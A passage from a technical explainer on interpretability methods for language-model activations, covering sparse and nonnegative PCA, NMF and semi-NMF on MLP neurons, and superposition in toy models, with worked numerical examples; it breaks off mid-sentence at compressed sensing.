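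Their remedy is to keep only the coordinates with the largest sample variances, run PCA on those, and set small loadings to zero. If the true direction is sparse enough, the estimate converges even when $d$ is much larger than $n$. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 1,024 samples, the method kept 372 coordinates and reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 13. However, *Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts* (2011) identifies conditions under which even an idealised "oracle" version of sparse PCA fails.

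A formula in *Non-negative Principal Component Analysis* (Montanari and Richard, 2014) shows when this matters for language models. Let $\beta$ be the variance of the signal along its direction, divided by the noise variance per coordinate, and let $\alpha = d/n$. When both $d$ and $n$ are large, the cosine between the first component and the true direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \alpha/\beta^2}{1 + \alpha/\beta}} \quad \text{if } \beta > \sqrt{\alpha}, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

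With 3,072 neurons and a million independent samples, a signal as strong as the noise ($\beta = 1$) gives a cosine of 0.997 between PCA's estimate and the true direction, so PCA has no sampling problem. With 300 contrasting prompts, the ratio of neurons to samples, $\alpha$, is 10.24, and PCA does not find the signal unless $\beta$ exceeds 3.2. At $\beta = 10$, the cosine is still only 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees. The statistical case for sparse PCA is therefore strongest for small, hand-built sets of prompts. These figures are only a guide, because the background in real activations comes partly from other features and is not equal in all directions.

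### MLP neurons and the residual stream

All these benefits depend on what the axes represent. D'Aspremont and colleagues motivate sparse loadings with data whose coordinates have a physical meaning, such as genes. MLP neurons are a reasonable counterpart because they form a privileged basis, and a researcher can inspect and ablate each neuron in a five-neuron component.

The sparsity constraint has little meaning in the residual stream. A direction with one nonzero loading may have hundreds after a rotation that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so sparse PCA would return different components for two models that behave identically. The axes aren't completely arbitrary in practice, since massive activations occur in a few coordinates, but a sparse method would probably just find those coordinates.

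Scale also matters for MLP neurons, because a neuron with a large variance is more likely to enter a component even if it barely affects the layer's output. Weighting the error by $W_2^\top W_2$ would account for each neuron's effect on the output, but it would mix the neurons and destroy the sparsity. A compromise is to multiply each neuron's activations by the length of its column in $W_2$, which keeps the neurons separate and makes variance reflect how much each one writes to the residual stream.

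There is very little evidence that sparse PCA helps with language models. The studies above tested it on timber, gene expression, heartbeats and simulated data, not on language model activations. The argument for using it on MLP neurons is plausible but rests on an analogy with genes. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a component with only five such neurons could still be hard to name.

### Sparsity over time in brain recordings

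Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings of many neurons, and one recent solution makes the scores sparse instead of the loadings. Zimnik, An and colleagues introduced sparse component analysis (SCA) in 2026. They reasoned that a brain uses different computations at different times, so each component should be active during only part of a task. As Musacchio explains in *Sparse component analysis*, the linear version minimises

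$$\|X - SD\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}} \|S\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \|DD^\top - I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute scores. (This leaves out offsets and an optional weighting of time points.) The last term discourages the method from splitting one process into several nearly identical components. Each direction also has unit length, since otherwise the scores could shrink while the directions grew.

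Suppose two processes never overlap, so the scores are always $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ and their absolute values sum to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same reconstruction, but both scores then have a size of 0.71 and the sum rises to 1.41. A penalty on this sum is therefore lower for the original axes. This holds even when the two processes have equal variance and PCA can't distinguish the axes, because the penalty depends on which scores occur together. The covariance matrix doesn't contain this information, so sparse PCA can't use it.

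Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that reached for a target, held the position and returned. Individual neurons and principal components mixed the stages of the task. Of the eight SCA components, three were active mainly before the movement, three around it, and two while the monkey held its position. SCA used no information about the stages. It reconstructed the recordings about as well as a weighted version of PCA.

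The penalty does not depend on the order of the rows, so the same method would work on tokens. However, it needs features that are often active separately. Musacchio notes that when two processes overlap too much, the sparsest axes may capture what they share and how they differ. This could easily happen in text with features such as "is in French" and "contains accented letters".

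## Nonnegative PCA and nonnegative factorisation

PCA can describe a token as a lot of one component minus some of another, which makes the components hard to interpret individually. Requiring entries to be nonnegative limits this cancellation. In the template $X \approx SD$, nonnegative PCA constrains the loadings $D$, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) constrains the scores $S$, and nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) constrains both.

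### Why forbidding cancellation gives parts

Suppose one feature activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 3 and 4. A token with only the first feature has activations $(1,1,0,0)$. The sum and difference of the two feature directions can reconstruct it:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1) + \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1) = (1,1,0,0).$$

The first term adds activity to neurons 3 and 4, which are silent, and the second term subtracts it. In NMF no term can subtract, so an exact reconstruction of this token can use only directions that are zero on neurons 3 and 4. The directions therefore tend to cover groups of neurons that are active together while others are silent. This argument does not apply if every neuron is active on every token.

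Constraining only one matrix to be nonnegative still allows some cancellation. Nonnegative PCA can subtract one direction from another, and semi-NMF allows the reconstruction above because both scores are positive. But semi-NMF prevents a direction from having a different meaning at each end. A principal component might have French text at its positive end and Python code at its negative end, whereas semi-NMF needs a separate direction for each.

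Requiring loadings to be nonnegative also makes sense only if their sign has a fixed meaning. It does for ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, but not in the residual stream, where we can flip any axis without changing the model's behaviour. Llama and Gemma models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, one of which can have either sign. If we flip the signs of the weights that produce that number and of the neuron's column in $W_2$, the model's output doesn't change, so nonnegative loadings have no fixed meaning in these models. Semi-NMF doesn't have this problem, because the flip changes only the signs of loadings, and semi-NMF allows either sign.

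### One nonnegative component

For a single component, nonnegative PCA solves

$$\max_v\ v^\top C v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 = 1,\ \ v_i \ge 0 \text{ for every neuron } i.$$

If two neurons have unit variance and a covariance of −0.5, their first principal component is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 1.5. Any unit-length combination with positive weights on both neurons has a variance below 1, so the best nonnegative component is one neuron alone. The nonnegativity constraint therefore separates neurons that tend to fire at different times.

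If every covariance is positive, requiring nonnegative loadings doesn't change the first component. Replacing each loading with its absolute value can't lower any term $C_{ij}v_iv_j$, so some vector of greatest variance has no negative loadings. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, this vector is unique up to sign and all its loadings are strictly positive. In the four-neuron example used for sparse PCA, the first component, with equal loadings on all four neurons, is therefore also the first nonnegative component, so nonnegativity alone doesn't make a component sparse.

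Negative covariances make nonnegative PCA hard. Montanari and Richard note that the problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is the largest set of points with no connections between them. If each connected pair has a large negative covariance and every other pair has a covariance of 1, putting much weight on a connected pair lowers the variance, so the best nonnegative vector spreads its weight over the largest independent set. Ordinary PCA doesn't have this difficulty because it can give connected points opposite signs.

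### Orthogonal components cannot share a neuron

Sparsity appears once we ask for several orthogonal components. If $v$ and $w$ are nonnegative and orthogonal, then

$$v_1w_1 + v_2w_2 + \dots + v_dw_d = 0,$$

and no term in the sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each neuron can therefore have a nonzero loading in at most one component. Ten components of an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons have at most 3,072 nonzero loadings between them, or about 307 each on average.

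This makes it a bad idea to find the components one after another. If all the covariances are positive, the first component uses every neuron and leaves none for the second. We have to fit them together by maximising their total variance. In the four-neuron example, fitting two components together splits the neurons into the correlated pairs $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$. Sparse PCA finds the same components with a limit of two neurons, but here we don't have to choose the limit.

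Alternatively, we can subtract from the data what the first component explains and fit a nonnegative component to the rest. In the same example, this second component has equal loadings on one of the two pairs. It shares those two neurons with the first component, so the two components are no longer orthogonal.

Disjoint groups are easy to interpret because each neuron belongs to one component, but they suit only features that share no neurons. A polysemantic neuron should appear in several components, which is impossible when the components are both orthogonal and nonnegative.

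### Projected power iteration

The simplest algorithm adds one step to the power method. We multiply the current vector by $C$, set negative entries to zero, and rescale to unit length. For the two neurons with a covariance of −0.5, a start at $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives $(0.93, 0.37)$ after one round. The next multiplication gives $(0.74, -0.09)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ after zeroing the negative entry and rescaling. Starting from $(0.6, 0.8)$ selects the other neuron.

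Montanari and Richard analyse a variant called approximate message passing, which also subtracts a multiple of the previous round's estimate. This correction lets them exactly predict the algorithm's accuracy on large data matrices. They assume the data consists of one true nonnegative direction plus independent noise. Under that assumption, the algorithm comes close to the optimum in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the dimension, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

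They also show how much the constraint helps when samples are few. With $\alpha = d/n$ and $\beta$ for the signal-to-noise ratio, as before, the constraint lowers PCA's detection threshold for $\beta$ from $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. When very few loadings are nonzero, the cosine between the estimated and true directions above the new threshold approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2 - \alpha/2}{\beta^2 + \alpha\beta/2}}.$$

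With 3,072 neurons and 300 prompts, the nonnegativity constraint lowers the threshold from 3.2 to about 2.3. At $\beta = 3$, PCA's estimate is uninformative, while the nonnegative estimate has a cosine of 0.40 with the true direction. At $\beta = 10$, the cosine is 0.67 for PCA and 0.79 for the nonnegative estimate.

A high cosine is less impressive when the true direction is dense. A vector of random Gaussian numbers with their signs dropped has a cosine of about 0.8 with equal loadings on every neuron, without using any data. The theory also covers only one component and assumes that the true loadings are nonnegative. An MLP feature may excite some neurons and suppress others, and nonnegative PCA would then miss part of it however many samples we collect.

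### Hexagons from place cells

Place cells in a rat's brain fire when the animal is in one particular spot, while grid cells fire at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016) simulates 625 place cells in an animal wandering around a room and looks for the leading component of their activity. Ordinary PCA gave square lattices, but nonnegative PCA, which forbids negative loadings, gave hexagonal ones like those of grid cells.

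They scored each pattern for how closely it resembled a hexagonal grid. Over about 1,500 simulations, the average score was 1.13 with the nonnegativity constraint and 0.27 without it. Adding the constraint lowered a similar score for squareness from 0.89 to 0.10. A small neural network that learned its weights with a local rule got almost the same hexagonal scores as direct nonnegative PCA.

If the place cells cover the room evenly, the principal components are waves across it. Waves of the same wavelength have the same variance whatever their orientation, so stripes, squares and hexagons made from them are equally good solutions to PCA unless the walls of the room make the variances differ. The nonnegativity constraint changes which shape is best, because a nonnegative pattern needs a constant added to lift its troughs to zero. The constant takes up part of the component's unit length but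 captures no variance, because the inputs average to zero.

| Pattern | Mean square of the waves | Constant needed | Share of squared length in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (one wave) | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Squares (two waves) | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| Hexagons (three waves) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

Hexagons waste the least on the constant. This comparison uses a single wavelength, so it is an illustration and not a proof.

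Whether hexagonal grids appear depends on the inputs. Dordek and colleagues got none from place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. They needed inputs with zero mean, such as cells with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory ring. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, object that nobody has observed such place cells, and that many of the more realistic alternatives don't produce grids. They add that the grids from these models fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring grid cells in a real brain are shifted copies of one another with the same orientation.

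In this study, the same place-cell activity gives square or hexagonal lattices depending on the constraint. This matters when interpreting components, because the lattice's shape depends as much on the method as on the data. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) found the same dependence with a different learning rule. Its sparse network produced hexagonal cells only with the nonnegativity constraint.

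### Nonnegative matrix factorisation

NMF applies to data that are themselves nonnegative. It solves

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\ D \ge 0} \|X - SD\|_F^2.$$

The classic algorithm starts from positive random matrices and alternates two updates:

$$S \leftarrow S \odot \frac{XD^\top}{SDD^\top}, \qquad D \leftarrow D \odot \frac{S^\top X}{S^\top S D},$$

where $\odot$ and the fraction lines act entry by entry. Everything on the right is nonnegative, so the results are too. Suppose a token's activations are $(3,1)$, the only direction is $(1,1)$ and the current score is 1. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 2, so the score doubles to 2, which is the best fit. With more directions, each round generally moves only part of the way. An entry that reaches zero stays there, because multiplying it can't bring it back.

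Montanari and Richard credit Lee and Seung with showing in 1999 that NMF picks out parts of images and topics in collections of documents. But NMF doesn't always have a unique solution. Suppose two features correspond exactly to two neurons, and the data contain two tokens with activations $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reconstruct both tokens exactly. The tokens' activation vectors, used as directions, also reconstruct both tokens exactly, although each vector is a mixture of the two features.

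The usual condition for ruling out such mixtures is separability, which requires each feature to have an anchor neuron that no other feature activates. The example satisfies separability, so separability alone doesn't rule them out. If each feature also has a pure token, where only that feature is active, then an exact factorisation with as many directions as features is unique apart from the order and scale of the directions.

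The proof uses only the pure tokens and the anchor neurons, whose block of $X$ is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. Any exact factorisation writes this block as a product of two nonnegative $k \times k$ matrices. Nonnegative terms cannot cancel, so the product can equal this block only if each matrix has exactly one nonzero entry in every row and column. The rows of $X$ for the pure tokens are therefore rescaled copies of the directions in any exact factorisation.

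This is an advantage over PCA, which can't separate non-orthogonal features even with perfect data. But Montanari and Richard point out that results of this type assume little or no noise. Polysemantic neurons also make anchors harder to find in a language model.

### Concepts in image networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU, so their activations are nonnegative and NMF can be applied directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes CRAFT, a method that finds the concepts a classifier uses and estimates how important each one is. CRAFT runs NMF on the activations for many crops of images from one class. The crops that score highest along one of the resulting directions show what that direction represents, such as a wheel or a patch of fur.

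CRAFT was designed to address a weakness of heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. In Fel's experiments with users, heat maps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. CRAFT also shows what the network detects in the highlighted parts.

When the layer feeds directly into a linear classifier, NMF also makes importance easy to compute. If $w$ holds the classifier's weights for a class, the evidence for that class, apart from a constant, is

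$$x^\top w \approx \sum_j s_j\,(d_j^\top w),$$

where $s_j$ is the image's score along direction $d_j$. Each concept contributes its score times a fixed number. Because scores can't be negative, a concept's presence always pushes the prediction the same way.

NMF's directions were also more stable than PCA's in the ResNet50 comparison by Fel and colleagues. But transformer activations usually include negative values, and Barez and colleagues warn that preparing them for NMF may distort their structure. For example, shifting every activation to make it positive adds the same large vector to every token and removes the zeros that made NMF find parts. Most work on language models therefore uses semi-NMF.

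### Nonnegative scores cost almost no accuracy

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that the best semi-NMF with $k$ directions is at least as accurate as the truncated SVD with $k-1$. Semi-NMF's constraint on the scores therefore increases the reconstruction error by no more than dropping one direction from the SVD would.

The construction is short. Take any $k-1$ directions and add one more, equal to minus their sum:

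$$d_k = -(d_1 + \dots + d_{k-1}).$$

The $k$ directions now add up to zero, so we can add the same number to all of a token's scores without changing its reconstruction. If a token had scores $(2, -3)$ along two directions, its scores along the three directions become $(2, -3, 0) + 3 = (5, 0, 3)$, none of which is negative.

Requiring nonnegative scores often doesn't increase the approximation error. For nonnegative activations, Gillis and Kumar show that under a mild condition a single SVD gives an optimal semi-NMF with the same $k$. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, every token then has a positive score along the first singular direction. We can add a large enough multiple of those scores to each other column of $S$ to make it nonnegative, then adjust the directions in $D$ so that the product $SD$ stays the same. The error therefore stays at the Eckart–Young minimum.

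This weakens the case that nonnegative scores alone make directions interpretable. We can apply the same construction to principal components, or to any rotation of them, and get a valid semi-NMF each time, so the constraint does little to narrow the choice of directions. We need another criterion to choose between them, such as sparse loadings.

When a single SVD doesn't solve the problem, finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even for one direction, and in some cases no best solution exists. In practice, people update the two matrices in turn. Gillis and Kumar tested the extra-direction construction as a starting point for these updates and found that, despite its guarantee, it did worse than a random start in most cases.

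### Semi-NMF on MLP neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, combined semi-NMF with sparse loadings. They applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 directions per layer. In the notation used here, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fill $S$ with random numbers between 0 and 1.
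2. Hold $S$ fixed and solve for the directions by least squares:
$$D \leftarrow (S^\top S + \lambda I)^{-1} S^\top X,$$
where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.
3. In each direction, keep the 1% of loadings with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This is the winner-take-all step.
4. Hold $D$ fixed and update the scores:
$$S \leftarrow S \odot \sqrt{\frac{[XD^\top]_+ + S\,[DD^\top]_-}{[XD^\top]_- + S\,[DD^\top]_+}}.$$
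5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result settles.

Here $[A]_+$ keeps the positive entries of $A$, and $[A]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The matrix $XD^\top$ measures how well each token matches each direction, and a good match raises the score. The matrix $DD^\top$ measures how much the directions overlap, and a positive overlap lowers the scores of directions that explain the same activity. As in NMF, a score that reaches zero stays at zero. Gillis and Kumar add that this kind of update may not converge to a stationary point and is slower than updating one column of scores at a time.

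The step keeps 1% of the 14,336 neurons in each Llama-3.1-8B MLP, so each direction uses about 143 neurons. For GPT-2 small, which has fewer neurons, it keeps 5%, or about 154. Multiplying a direction by $W_2$ gives what it adds to the residual stream. The scores show which tokens gave rise to the direction, so a separate search for examples is unnecessary.

The winner-take-all step contributed less to the scores than its role might suggest. Shafran and colleagues tried keeping 1%, 5% and 10% of the loadings in Llama and concluded that 1% was best on both of their tests. For steering, 1% was best or tied for best in every layer. But for detection, 10% scored higher than 1% in four of the six layers, and all the differences were small compared with the spread between directions. The better argument for 1% is that it performs about as well as 10% and a group of 143 neurons is easier to study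 than a group of 1,434.

### Detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues trained on only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from a public collection of SAE features and asked a language model to write ten sentences for each. They compared the resulting directions with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and with 100-latent SAEs that they trained on the same sentences.

The detection test asks whether a direction responds to the concept it seems to represent. A language model describes each direction from the text that activates it most, then writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't. For each sentence, the test records the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any token's activations. The detection score is

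$$\log \frac{\text{average similarity on matching sentences}}{\text{average similarity on neutral sentences}}.$$

More than three quarters of the semi-NMF directions had a positive score. They scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and better than the small SAEs. In Llama, the average score ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, a typical direction was about 20 times as similar to matching text as to non-matching text in the first layer, and about 1.6 times in the last.

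To test steering, the researchers added each direction to the activations, at seven strengths and with both signs, while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for fluency, and the researchers kept each direction's best combined score. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

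This is an impressive result for an unsupervised method, but the absolute scores were low. Llama's average ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. In later layers, the description of a direction was also based on the output tokens it promotes, so the test partly measures whether promoting certain tokens produces text about them. That is easier than steering towards a concept identified from the input.

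The comparison with SAEs is also somewhat uneven. The small SAEs were trained on very little data, whereas SAEs normally train on millions of tokens, and Shafran and colleagues report that the training was unstable. The public SAEs were trained on far more data, but the test used a random 100 of their latents, many of which may represent narrower things than the 20 concepts in the semi-NMF data. The results show that semi-NMF works well on a small dataset with clear themes, but they don't show which method finds better features in general text.

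Starting from random numbers, k-means clusters or an SVD gave similar average scores, and k-means needed fewer than half as many rounds as a random start. Another gap is that these averages don't show whether the different starts found the same directions. The construction by Gillis and Kumar gives reason to doubt that they did.

### Neurons shared between features

Because each direction uses few neurons, researchers can check which neurons appear in several directions. Shafran and colleagues found that the directions for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday had more in common with each other than with the weekdays.

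They tested this in GPT-2 Large by amplifying groups of neurons and measuring the change in the logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities) for the seven days of the week. Amplifying the shared core raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. For example, amplifying the neurons exclusive to Sunday raised the logit for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six.

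This is better evidence than overlap alone, because it shows that the shared and exclusive neurons have different effects on the output. But it comes from one prompt and one family of concepts. The measurements cover only the names of days, so they don't show whether the core neurons also raise unrelated words.

Semi-NMF can put the same core neuron in all seven directions. Orthogonal nonnegative PCA could not have found this structure, because it would have had to assign each core neuron to a single day.

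Shafran and colleagues also ran semi-NMF repeatedly on the directions, each time producing fewer new ones. Directions for single days merged into broader ones for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days in general. In a wider test on 873 sentences, they took the ten tokens that each narrow direction promoted most and checked how many were among the top 50 for the corresponding broad direction. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for random pairs.

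The random pairs are a weak control. The second factorisation reconstructs each narrow direction from the broad ones, so related directions share neurons by construction and therefore have some of the same effects. Pairs with equal neuron overlap but no link in the hierarchy would be a more informative control.

### Limits of scale

The largest factorisation in these experiments had 500 directions, while SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents. If the 200 training sentences average 20 tokens each, the matrix $X$ has about 4,000 rows, fewer than the number of neurons in one Llama layer. Detection scores in layer 12 of Gemma fell as the number of directions $k$ increased, and Shafran and colleagues suspect that $k$ may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. They leave larger factorisations to future work and suggest replacing the multiplicative updates with projected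 gradient descent.

Barez and colleagues likewise describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and note that systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce. Small factorisations may still be enough for targeted work. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) runs semi-NMF on MLP activations from text about one concept and from neutral text, picks out the directions specific to the concept, and edits the MLP weights to erase them. A few hundred directions could be enough for this, because the researcher has already chosen the concept and only needs to find where the model represents it.

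## Why superposition defeats the best linear subspace

Sparse and nonnegative constraints help us choose directions, but they don't change how many features a linear method can separate. PCA returns at most $d$ components from $d$-dimensional activations. If a network stores more than $d$ features, some can't have a component of their own, however much data we collect. A nonlinear readout can still recover the features if few are active at once.

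### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the full list of features in a language model, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input $x$ has $N$ entries, one for the strength of each feature. Each entry is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and its nonzero values are uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $N$ columns compresses the input into an activation vector:

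$$h = Wx = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_NW_N.$$

Column $W_i$ is therefore the direction of feature $i$, and $h$ corresponds to one row of the activation matrix $X$. The network then tries to reconstruct $x$ from $h$ with one of two readouts:

$$x' = W^\top h + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature has an importance $I_i$, which represents how much the feature would help a real model's predictions. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$.

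### A linear readout keeps only the top features

All the features have the same variance, and the bias $b$ can account for their means. After dividing by that variance, the loss of the linear model is

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum "feature benefit". It is zero when every feature direction has unit length. The second sum is interference, which is zero when all the directions are orthogonal. At most $d$ nonzero directions can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so the two sums can't both be zero if $N > d$.

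The Eckart–Young theorem gives the best compromise. Let $Q$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{I_i}$. The loss equals

$$\|Q - QW^\top W\|_F^2,$$

and $QW^\top W$ has rank at most $d$. The loss is therefore at least the sum of the $N - d$ smallest importances. Giving each of the $d$ most important features its own orthogonal direction, and ignoring the rest, achieves this minimum. If the importances differ at the cut-off, no other choice does as well. The probability $p$ affects only the variance that we divided out, so the linear solution is the same for rare and common features.

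Elhage and colleagues trained both models with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances of $0.7^i$. The linear model kept the five most important features. The other fifteen account for about 17% of the total importance, which a linear readout has to lose.

### A ReLU makes room for more

When every feature was always active, the ReLU model also kept the top five. As features became rarer, it stored more than five. At first, the less important features shared dimensions in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions), while the most important features kept dimensions of their own. In the sparsest runs, all the stored features shared dimensions. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions followed the same pattern.

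An antipodal pair shows why rarity matters. Suppose two features share one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If the strengths are $(0.8, 0)$, the ReLU readout returns $(0.8, 0)$, whereas a linear readout would return −0.8 for the second feature. If the strengths are $(0.8, 0.5)$, the ReLU readout returns $(0.3, 0)$. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$.

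With equal importances, the average squared error of this pair is $p^2/3$. Giving the dimension to one feature and always guessing the mean for the other gives an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below $4/7$. If the second feature has only a tenth of the first one's importance, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 0.16, because interference now damages a feature that matters ten times as much. Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off in trained models and found sharp transitions between ignoring a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature a dimension of its own. Researchers at three other organisations replicated the basic results. One group found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions.

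In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same two-feature case to argue that any claim about superposition must specify the readout. As $p$ approaches zero, a ReLU explains nearly all the variance of both features, while the best linear readout of the same activation explains half. At $p = 0.01$, the figures for the pair above are 99.5% and 50%.

With more features, we can look at inputs with a single active feature, which are the most common nonzero inputs when $p$ is small enough. If the active feature has strength 1, summing the loss over the choice of feature gives

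$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

This is the linear loss with a ReLU inside each term. If $b_j$ is zero or negative, a negative dot product now adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can also cancel a small positive dot product.

But sparsity doesn't guarantee that a network stores every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) trained toy models in which all features were equally common and important. Narrow models still stored some features and gave others almost no weight, while wider ones stored them all.

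### The limit for any linear readout

The toy model reads features out with the same matrix that it uses to write them. We can drop that restriction and let the readout be $Ah + b$ for any matrix $A$. Suppose the $N$ features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - AWx - b\|^2 = \|I - AW\|_F^2 + \|b\|^2,$$

where $I$ is now the $N \times N$ identity matrix. All $N$ singular values of $I$ are 1, and $AW$ has rank at most $d$. By the Eckart–Young theorem,

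$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - AWx - b\|^2 \ge N - d.$$

The features have a total variance of $N$, so a linear readout can explain at most $d/N$ of it. If GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream stored 10,000 such features, the limit would be 7.7%.

Using a nonlinear encoder to compute $h$ from $x$ wouldn't reduce the error. Every output $Ah + b$ would still lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of the $N$-dimensional feature space, possibly shifted away from the origin, and PCA already gives the smallest error for such a subspace. Correlations between features can lower this minimum error, which then becomes the sum of the $N - d$ smallest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix.

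Linear probes can succeed despite this bound partly because a probe used as a classifier ends with a threshold, which is nonlinear. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) derives a formula for the interference in large toy models. Suppose 1,000 dimensions store 10,000 features, each active on one token in 1,000. If we scale the readout so that it returns each feature's strength plus interference, the interference has a standard deviation of at least 0.055. Active features have an average strength of 0.5, so most of them stand out clearly.

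But the interference affects every token, while the feature appears on only one in 1,000, so the variance of the interference is nine times that of the feature. A linear readout has to shrink its output to a tenth to limit this noise, and it explains only 10% of the feature's variance, exactly $d/N$. A threshold of 0.2 removes nearly all the noise, but it also misses active features weaker than 0.2.

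When features have the same distribution, the linear model's error falls only linearly with the number of dimensions. Cowsik and colleagues show that the ReLU model's error drops much faster. Once $d/N$ is much larger than $p$, its error per feature is roughly $p^2/(d/N)$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about $p/3$ when the network stores nothing.

### Five features in a plane

Five features in two dimensions are enough to show what PCA does with superposition. When the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the toy model arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Let $f_1, \dots, f_5$ be unit vectors at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Their outer products add up to

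$$f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top + \dots + f_5f_5^\top = 2.5\,I.$$

If the strengths are independent with variance $v$, the covariance matrix of the activations is $2.5v\,I$. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so PCA can't single out an axis. Rotating the pentagon by any angle leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Two orthogonal features with a variance of $2.5v$ each would also produce the same matrix, so the covariance doesn't determine the number of features.

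Suppose the first principal component happens to lie along feature 1, and we keep only that component. The table shows each feature's score along it and how much of the feature's squared length remains. The last column gives the output of a ReLU readout with a bias of −0.309 when only feature 1 is active, at strength 1.

| Feature | Angle | Score along $f_1$ | Squared length kept | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
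| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.655 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0.655 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0.095 | 0 |

The component mixes all five features, even though it points exactly along one of them. Someone reading its top examples would see feature 1, but its lowest scores come from features 3 and 4. The ReLU readout uses both dimensions and outputs zero for the four inactive features.

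The bias also reduces the output for feature 1 to 0.691. Longer feature vectors can compensate, as Elhage and colleagues saw in their trained models. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the output for feature 1 is 1 and the other four outputs are still 0. The correction is exact only when the feature is at full strength, and an input of 0.5 gives 0.28.

The method fails when the wrong two features are active together. At strength 1 each, features 1 and 3 add up to

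$$f_1 + f_3 = 0.618\,f_2.$$

The activation is the same as when feature 2 is active alone at strength 0.618, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Two dimensions can hold five features only if such pairs are rarely active together.

The pentagon's flat spectrum is an example of a more general result. Cowsik and colleagues show that when all features have the same distribution, the product of the encoder and readout matrices minimises interference only if all its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. If the readout is the transpose of the encoder, as in the toy model, the activations at this minimum have the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot rank the directions.

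### Recovering sparse features from few dimensions

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, describes when superposed features are recoverable. Suppose at most $q$ features are active, and we know $W$ and the activation $h = Wx$. We look for the strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the activation:

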